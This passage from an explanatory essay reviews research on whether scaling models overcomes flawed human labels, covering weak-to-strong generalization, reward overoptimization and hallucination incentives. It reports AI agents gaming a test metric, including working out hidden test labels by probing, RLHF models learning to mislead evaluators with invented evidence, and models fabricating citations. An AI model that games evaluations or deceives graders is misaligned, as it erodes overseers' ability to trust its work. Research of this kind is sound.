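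But the comparison depends on what counts as information. At 10 bits per second, the same 16,000 hours amount to fewer than 600 million bits, and Chinchilla's training text contained about 7,000 times as many. Neither total for the child measures what the child learns, because most of the raw visual data is repetitive and the 10-bits-per-second rate covers only what a person uses for a task at a given moment. People born blind receive almost none of the visual data and still develop rich concepts, though they have touch, hearing and movement as well as language.

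The argument is stronger when it concerns which facts the data contains rather than how many bits. Two billion captions contain a huge amount of text, but hardly any mention that the cat is on the left, which a few seconds of video show in every frame. Labels also leave out such facts. Zheng and Meister note that a label placing a photograph in one of 1,000 categories extracts about 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits. Another million such labels would add up to 10 million more bits, but if the categories are dog breeds, none of those bits would concern where the dog is sitting.

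### Learning meaning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies very well, and eventually takes the place of one of the people. It can keep up small talk. But when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

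The octopus example assumes that the messages never contained the relevant information. A corpus that includes survival manuals, physics textbooks and stories about bears is much richer than two people's conversation. The argument that the octopus doesn't know what a stick *is* may still hold, but a model's error on a task depends on whether it gives good advice, which is a separate matter.

William Merrill and colleagues studied part of the question mathematically in 2021. Their learner can check whether two expressions in a programming language are equal in a given context, but it has no access to what either expression stands for. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can determine which expressions mean the same thing. If values can depend on context, there are languages for which no algorithm can do this in general. This worst-case limit doesn't show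 that ordinary human language is one of them. The positive result also doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller, since establishing that two expressions are equivalent doesn't establish what they refer to.

Text contains a good deal of indirect evidence about the physical world. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that partly matches how people perceive colours. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later showed that simple probes could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal activity. The models picked up these relations from how people write about colours and places, without anyone labelling the colours or coordinates for them.

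Other parts of human concepts are harder to recover. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four models rated about 4,400 words. Some ratings were of general qualities, such as how pleasant or concrete something is. Others were of how much people experience it through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body.

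Researchers tested whether each model's ratings of each quality resembled an individual's at least as closely as another person's ratings did. In 16 of 28 comparisons for general qualities, they found no evidence that the model fell short. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. People may write less about how movements feel, or text may be a poor substitute for moving.

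GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, matched people more closely than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM did, especially on qualities related to vision. This suggests that images supply some of what text leaves out, although the newer models differed in other ways too. GPT-4 also matched people on taste about as well as people matched each other, and GPT-3.5 did not. Since images don't convey flavours directly, much of that improvement probably came from text or from better use of it.

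Results for more recent models are mixed. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 qualities, such as colour, emotion and movement. Larger models did better, but the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, below an estimated maximum of 0.87.

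In another task, the models listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People often mention feelings and personal experiences, while the models gave more word associations. The researchers sorted the answers into four types and measured whether models and people used each type for the same words. The highest correlation between models and people was 0.38, out of an estimated maximum of 0.97, and larger models did not reliably do better. A second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result.

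Models that had only been pretrained were moderately closer to people, so later training seems to have widened this gap, and text alone may not be responsible for it. The gap is also not clearly an error, because developers do not train models to have human associations. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human maximum when rating words but only 32% when listing associations. What the models produced unprompted was a poor guide to what they could provide when asked, as with the people writing captions.

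## Strong models trained on weaker judgments

If a model has knowledge that it doesn't use unprompted, the labels only have to elicit that knowledge. This is the main reason to expect that scaling can remove human error. A large model could use flawed labels to learn what people want, then do the task better than the labelers.

In the grading job, suppose the company hires graders who are right only 70% of the time. A large language model trained on many textbooks may already represent the distinction between right and wrong answers, along with many others, such as polite or rude and long or short. If half of the answers are right, the right-or-wrong distinction matches 70% of the grades, while an irrelevant one matches about 50%. Training therefore favours the right-or-wrong distinction, and the trained model may be correct far more than 70% of the time.

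However, a model can also learn to predict what the graders would say. If the graders' mistakes follow a pattern, these predictions can match every grade, including the wrong ones, so they fit the grades better than correct judgments would. Whether the model outperforms the graders depends on whether it learns to predict their grades or to judge correctly.

A model can also combine its own knowledge with its teacher's. Goel and colleagues ask how a student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by training on labels from a teacher that is 70% accurate. If the two make unrelated errors, at least one of them is right on 88% of questions, which leaves plenty of room to improve on both accuracies. That room shrinks as their errors become more similar.

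### How much of the gap a student closes

A direct test would need a model that is better than people at some task, and a reliable way to check its answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a stand-in at OpenAI, with a small model in place of the people. Their experiment has three steps:

- Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This model is the teacher.
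- Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
- Train the same large model on correct labels instead. Its score is the ceiling.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student scores higher than the teacher. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, measures how far the student gets towards the ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

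A PGR of 0 means the student performs only as well as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as correct ones.

In one of the smaller experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that labelled 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. The student was a simple classifier that used the internal features of DINO, another image model. The student scored 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. It therefore beat AlexNet by 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 42%. DINO had learned from pictures without any labels, so the student can't simply have remembered the correct ones.

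### Results from the GPT-4 family

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The models had to answer yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets, find the best first move in chess puzzles, and predict which of two ChatGPT responses people had preferred (reward modelling).

| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
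|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Fell |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

Student models beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but the margin was smallest on reward modelling, the task most like learning from human judgment. Burns and colleagues did not find out why. They concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to models that are better than people without new methods.

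Some changes to the training helped, but no single method worked on all three tasks. On the language questions, one change was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, it helped to use models of intermediate sizes, each labelling examples for a slightly larger one. For reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points.

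The students copied some of their teachers' errors. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language questions and 5 points on reward modelling, but finding that peak requires correct answers.

One result directly supports the optimists. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

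### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of a teacher's errors matters when its accuracy stays the same. They used science questions and a student that could use all the internal features of a language model. One set of teachers could use only some of those features, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly, and it did little better than they did. When the researchers replaced these teachers' errors with random ones at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

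In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) explain this mathematically for a simple kind of student. The student learns only how to weight a fixed set of features, which limits the functions it can express. It has unlimited labels from the teacher and finds the function it can express with the lowest average squared difference from those labels.

Write the teacher's label as $f + e$, where $f$ is the correct answer and $e$ is the teacher's error. The error splits into two parts, $e = e_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{out}}$. The student can express the first part. The second is uncorrelated with everything the student can express. If $\|e\|^2$ is the average squared size of the error, then

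$$\text{teacher's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

$A$ is the error that the student would have even with correct labels, because its features can't fully express the right answer. The student inherits all of $e_{\text{in}}$ and none of $e_{\text{out}}$, so it has a lower error than its teacher when $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$.

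Suppose a teacher gives extra points to long essays. A student model trained on those scores learns to give the same extra points if length is one of its features. If the teacher instead gives extra points to essays that arrived on a Monday, and the student's features are unrelated to the day, the best fit averages out the bonus.

In Li and Cai's example, $A$ is 2 and the teachers have an average error of 5 in each of two cases:

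| | Inherited part | Filtered part | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the error is outside the student's reach | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Most of the error is within the student's reach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The teachers are equally accurate, but training on their labels helps in the first case and hurts in the second. A less accurate teacher can be the better choice. By the same formula, if a teacher has an error of 9 and the student filters out 8 of it, the student also ends up with an error of 3. If a teacher has an error of 4 and the student inherits all of it, the student ends up with an error of 6.

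Under this formula, scaling the student by giving it more features reduces $A$ but also lets it express more of the teacher's error. A student that could express every function would have an $A$ of 0 and would copy its teacher exactly, so its error would be 5 in both cases. In this model, the student does better than its teacher because of some limit on what it can express.

The limit can take other forms. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists two from earlier theories: a penalty that favours simpler fits, and stopping the training early. It then studies a student that has neither restraint and shares the teacher's capacity and training rule, but has a limited number of labels. When there are too few labels to determine all its parameters, this student can't reproduce the teacher exactly either.

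### Why unlabelled data can't identify a good teacher

Li and Cai prove that comparing a teacher's and a student's answers on examples without known correct answers isn't enough to tell whether the teacher's errors are the kind that the student filters out. Developers can usually get plenty of such examples, and it would be useful to know this in advance.

In their proof, each example consists of three coin tosses, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth +1 or −1. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. One teacher's label is always $2u + z + v$, so the student learns $2u + z$. The correct answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ in one world and $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ in the other.

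In the first world, the teacher has an average squared error of 3.25 and its student 4.25, so the company should use the teacher's answers. In the second world, the teacher's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so it should use the student's answers. The examples, the teacher's labels and the student's predictions are identical in both worlds, so without any correct answers to compare them with, no method of choosing is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

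A small set of correct labels can resolve this. To decide how much weight to give each of $m$ teachers, developers need to estimate at most $m-1$ numbers, however many features the student has. The expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of correct labels. With three teachers, a few hundred correct labels might be enough to estimate the two numbers well.

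Li and Cai's results apply to squared error and to students whose predictions are linear in the labels, conditions that ordinary language-model training does not meet. Their experiments use only artificial data. In one experiment, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teacher's errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. It is still unknown how often developers misjudge real teachers by relying on accuracy.

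### Students that improve when their teachers don't

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most striking theoretical result in favour of weak-to-strong training. Its models compute many random features of each input and learn to weight them, with a penalty on large weights. The teacher trains on $n$ labels that are correct apart from random noise. The student trains only on the teacher's labels for new inputs.

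A teacher whose penalty is too weak fits the noise in its training labels, and its error may not fall at all as $n$ grows. A well-tuned student of this teacher can still reach the minimax rate, the fastest fall in error that any method can guarantee for problems of this kind. In one case the theory covers, that rate is $n^{-2/3}$, so a thousand times as much data reduces the student's error a hundredfold, even if the teacher's error does not fall.

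This is possible because the teacher's labels still contain the information from its $n$ training examples. They also contain random fluctuations from noise that the teacher did not average out properly, and the student smooths these out.

The theory assumes that the original noise is random and averages to zero, so it doesn't cover a mistake that every labeler makes. It also assumes that the strength of the features and their importance to the target decline as power laws, and that the student's penalty and size are well chosen. If the teacher is already well tuned, no student can improve on its rate.

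A larger student isn't always better in this theory. When it has an almost unlimited supply of the teacher's labels, it must have *fewer* features than the teacher to improve on the teacher's rate. Size can help in a second case, where the teacher makes errors because it has too few features, even if its training labels contain no noise. A student with more features can sometimes reduce these errors faster than its teacher, but only under narrower conditions.

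Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a teacher whose only weakness is its size. It has unlimited correct data, and the student is infinitely large. The student learns different components of the teacher's answers at different speeds. After training for time $t$, it has learned a share

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

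of a component with speed $\psi$. Suppose the correct answer lies in a component with a speed of 1 and much of the teacher's error in a component with a speed of 0.01. At time 10, the student has learned more than 99.99% of the first and less than 10% of the second. At time 1,000, it has learned nearly all of both.

For some targets, stopping training at the right time gives the student an error roughly equal to the square of the teacher's, on a scale where 1 is the error of a model that has learned nothing. An error of 1% would fall to about 0.01%. No stopping time can do better than the square. If training never stops, the student's error equals the teacher's. These results come from approximate formulas that closely match simulations.

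### Unlimited labels from one teacher

Burns and colleagues likewise expected that, with infinite data, a student in their experiments trained only to match its teacher's labels would imitate the teacher perfectly, and the PGR would be zero. The human-bounded intelligence theorem describes this case when it assumes perfect training.

A fixed model gives the same label every time it sees the same example. Like errors that all graders share, its errors therefore don't average out, even if they look haphazard.

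Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the approach to this limit with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to the next token, instead of learning from the text itself. They model the student's loss on real text as

$$L_S = L_T + k\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

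where $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's size and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The positive factor $k$ depends on how the teacher compares with what the student could have learned alone. As the student and its data grow, the second term goes to zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

Busbridge and colleagues assumed this convergence rather than measuring it. They chose the formula partly because an infinitely capable student should be able to copy any teacher. The second term is always positive, so under the formula no student can beat its teacher, yet some of their students did. Since the formula fitted the measured losses to within about 1%, those students probably beat their teachers only slightly.

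Two of their other findings are better evidence because they don't depend on the formula's limit. First, given enough training tokens, a student that learned from real text always overtook one that learned from a teacher. Second, a student with 198 million parameters became overconfident when it learned only which token its teacher considered most likely, and increasing its training data from about 4 billion tokens to well over 100 billion made the overconfidence worse. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, more data improved its calibration, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

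The same increase in scale therefore reduced an error under one training signal and increased it under another. The single most likely token is a biased guide to how often each token occurs, and the student learned that bias more thoroughly with more data.

### Methods found by AI agents

Better training methods might keep a student from copying its teacher even when labels are plentiful. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), AI agents searched for such methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the study in detail. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses was better.

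Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. They reached a PGR of 0.97, so the student did almost as well as if it had trained on the correct labels.

Several of the agents' methods use the student's knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the student's internal grouping of them, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Another starts by recording which response the student picks before any fine-tuning. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for annotators, and combines the student's choices with the teacher's labels to produce corrected labels. After training the student on these,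 it repeats the estimate with the improved student. This method reached 0.78.

The 0.97 figure probably overstates how well the best method works in general. The agents could submit predictions and see their PGR on the test data as often as they liked, so they could select whatever happened to do well on it. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Some worked out the correct labels of individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but repeated selection on the same test can inflate a score even without cheating.

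Tests on other tasks are more informative. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, twice the best result from the human-tuned methods. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's initial judgments, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within chance variation. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the label-correcting method, which had reached 0.78. They say the model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped, since they tried only a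 forced choice between A and B.

Both failures fit the argument for weak-to-strong generalization. The methods elicit knowledge the student model already has, so they help little when its knowledge of the task is limited or when nobody has found a way to elicit it.

The study also relied on correct answers, which would not be available for tasks that people can't judge. The student never saw these answers, but the agents needed them to calculate PGR and choose between methods. For much of the chat data, the "correct" labels were human ratings. A PGR near 1 on those examples means that the student recovered people's preferences from a small model's poor imitation of them, including any mistakes people had made.

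### Whether people's errors are as easy to filter

All of these experiments use a small model's errors in place of human errors. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make the results look too good, because large language models learn from human text and are likely to be very good at predicting what people will say. The student models had never been trained to predict a small model's mistakes, so these were harder to imitate than a human teacher's would be.

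"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme version of this concern by adding the teacher's answer to every question, for example "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student learned to copy that answer, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the reward for confidence. Real human labels are not this easy to predict, but the experiment shows that most of the benefit can disappear when the teacher is easy to imitate.

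A student is less likely to filter out an error if it can easily predict when the error will occur. In another synthetic test, Burns and colleagues put all the teacher's errors on the longest questions, and students began to copy these errors much sooner than they copied a small model's errors. Some common human errors are also very predictable, such as raters' preference for long responses and for agreement with the user.

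Other human errors should be easier to filter out than a small model's. A tired grader's mistakes are close to random, whereas a small model makes the same mistake every time it sees the same question. People also correct many of each other's mistakes in text that a large model has read. The chess models outplayed the weaker players they learned from, which shows that a model can beat its human teachers when their blunders vary enough.

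A second difference makes the experiments look optimistic. GPT-4's training text contained many examples of people doing similar tasks well, so the student could have learned much of what it needed from them. No such examples exist for a task that nobody does well. The AlexNet experiment partly answers this objection, since DINO was trained without labels, but sorting photographs into familiar categories is very different from judging research that no person can check.

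Nobody seems to have compared human errors with a small model's errors in the same experiment. Burns and colleagues suggested using eight-year-olds as teachers, which would provide human errors on questions that adults can check. To isolate how the pattern of errors affects the students, researchers would need three equally accurate sets of labels for the same questions: one from people, one from a small model and one with random mistakes. If students of increasing size recovered as much of the gap from the human labels as from the small model's, the existing results would be a fair guide to human supervision. If their PGR on the human labels fell as they grew, larger models would be getting better at copying people's mistakes.

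## Optimizing against human approval and human-written scores

The weak-to-strong experiments trained models to match a teacher's labels. RLHF instead searches for the responses that a reward model scores highest. The search finds good responses, but also ones that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except one worthless kind, which it scores above all others. If one response in a thousand is this kind, the error barely affects the reward model's accuracy on a typical sample of responses. But if a developer generates several responses to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-n, the chance of keeping a worthless response grows with the number generated. It is about 1% with 10 responses, 63% with 1,000, and over 99.9% with 10,000. Reinforcement learning can also exploit this flaw.

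Some errors make optimization less effective without making responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze a score that equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed error. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality on average, however high the score gets. Quality falls only if the errors behave differently, for example if they are larger for unusual responses. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length and then overrate answers far longer than any in that data.

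### A known reward that rises and then falls

To measure this effect, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

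The amount of optimization, $K$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a $K$ of 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

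The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A higher $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a higher $\beta$ means an earlier decline. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ with $\alpha$ fixed doubles the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000.

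Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher and later. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved results, but going through the same ones four times did not.

The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same $K$. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. It is encouraging that the larger model did not exploit the proxy's flaws sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

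Scaling the reward model and its data therefore reduced over-optimization. However, the experiment could not have detected an error floor caused by human mistakes, because the gold model defined the target and every label agreed with it. If the gold model had learned from people to overrate long answers, longer answers would have counted as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name the absence of this source of error as the main limitation of their work.

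Developers can also collect new comparisons during training, so that raters judge the kinds of responses the language model now produces. Under simplifying assumptions, spreading the same total distance $d$ over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. New comparisons can correct the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar responses, but not mistakes that the raters share.

### What a hundred times more comparisons buys

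Gao and colleagues did not find a clear formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and optimization $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The logarithm comes from picking the best of many responses. If response quality follows a normal distribution, the best of $n$ responses is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average. In the paper's model, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others, so the learner can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$.

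If the gain is exactly proportional to this formula and $K$ is large enough not to limit it, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by about a quarter. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, raises it by only another 17%. The gain keeps growing, so this is not an error floor, but each further increase requires far more data than the last. The formula also implies that developers should increase $K$ only in step with $\log M$. Optimizing beyond that point brings no benefit and may do harm.

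To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gains. In the noiseless tests, where the gold model's preferred response always won the comparison, it fitted better than the alternatives at all three proxy sizes. In the noisy tests, where random variation changed about a third of the labels, plain $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The researchers did not run noisy tests on the largest proxy.

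The exact curve is therefore uncertain, although growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse in every test. All the labels came from a model and the noise was random, so these tests leave out mistakes that people share. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses from a language model, and did not train the language model itself.

### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people

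*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

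For the passage questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built for the task and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

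RLHF barely improved the models' true accuracy, but it made people more likely to approve the models' answers. The table shows the increase in approval in percentage points and the evaluators' error rates before and after RLHF.

| Training | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
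| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and people approved far fewer wrong answers than after ordinary RLHF. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

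But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and reported, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passages at all. The language model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize it, so training could do little except make the arguments sound more persuasive.

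Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed near chance.

In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, the original researchers argue that the missing passage is realistic because people with little time cannot check long documents either. That fairly describes some human supervision, but it also narrows the result to cases where the reward contains almost no information about the truth. In those cases, optimizing for approval produces persuasion. The repeat experiment shows that the same kind of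 training can improve accuracy when that information is available.

The programming result is stronger evidence that RLHF can mislead people, because passing even two easy tests is some evidence that a program works. The training program also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human evaluators. Both teams used language models from 2024 or earlier, so neither result shows how often people approve wrong answers from 2026 models.

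### When a wrong answer costs no more than a blank

People also shape training by writing the rules for scoring answers. These rules can reward the wrong behaviour even when the whole answer key is correct.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep giving confident false answers, or hallucinations, because of how tests are scored. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines score answers this way.

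For example, a smaller model might know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and a larger one might know 90. Both models guess on the rest, and their guesses are right 10% of the time.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Usual score | Score with one point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |
| Smaller, leaves blanks | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
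| Larger, guesses | 91 | 9 | 0 | 91 | 82 |
| Larger, leaves blanks | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

Scaling reduces the number of false answers from 36 to 9 because the larger model can answer more questions correctly. But guessing still scores higher than not answering under the usual scoring, so the larger model has just as much incentive to guess when it lacks the answer. Deducting a point for each wrong answer makes guessing score lower than not answering at both sizes.

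Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering is better than leaving a blank when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is an arithmetic slip.) They want the most influential benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave most scores still favouring guesses.

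Scoring explains why models keep giving false answers, but Kalai and colleagues trace those answers to pretraining. Even if every sentence in the training text is true, a model can give false answers about facts it can't infer from a pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to answer at least about 20% of birthday questions falsely. This lower bound applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, which pretraining encourages.

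Later training can remove these false answers by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore argues that hallucinations are avoidable, even though no model of any size can answer every question. Giving a model a search tool helps it find more answers, but the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search fails.

### Whether scoring rules are the cause

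The mathematics shows that guessing raises test scores, but it doesn't show how much those scores influence what models learn. Benchmarks affect training indirectly, when developers use them to choose between methods. Reward models may add to the incentive to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn the same preference.

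Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested open models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters for signs of such an incentive, using 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% after pretraining alone to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations also raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the pretrained-only models.

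This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting the data, that the increase would be largest on the questions where the incentive to make up a source was strongest, and it was not. Models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations they can't supply. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes with it.

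Models also give users little warning when they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers that didn't, so a confident tone was only weak evidence that an answer was right. We would expect this if models gain nothing by admitting doubt, but it doesn't show that scoring rules cause it.

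Hallucination has decreased on some measures. Naboulsi cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its academic references and GPT-4 made up 18%. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates from spring 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. This rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, so a model that always guessed would score 100%, and the figures can't be compared with the citation rates. The large differences between leading models suggest that training choices strongly affect hallucination, but the figures come from a secondary source and the models differ in many ways.

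Penalizing wrong answers works only if graders can recognize the wrong answers. Suppose a model's guess has a 10% chance of being right, graders approve every correct answer, and the model gains a point for approval and loses one for rejection. If graders also approve 29.6% of wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did for programs before RLHF, a guess loses 0.27 points on average and the model does better to leave a blank. After RLHF, the wrong programs were more convincing and evaluators approved 47.9% of them. At that rate, the same guess gains 0.06 points on average under the same penalty, so the model does better to guess.

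## Training signals that do not come from human judgment

A persuasive answer can convince a human grader, but it doesn't change the result of running the code. In the grading job, the graders had to guess on about a fifth of the answers because they couldn't run the programs. Running each program and recording the result would provide the missing information, while training a larger model on the graders' guesses would not.

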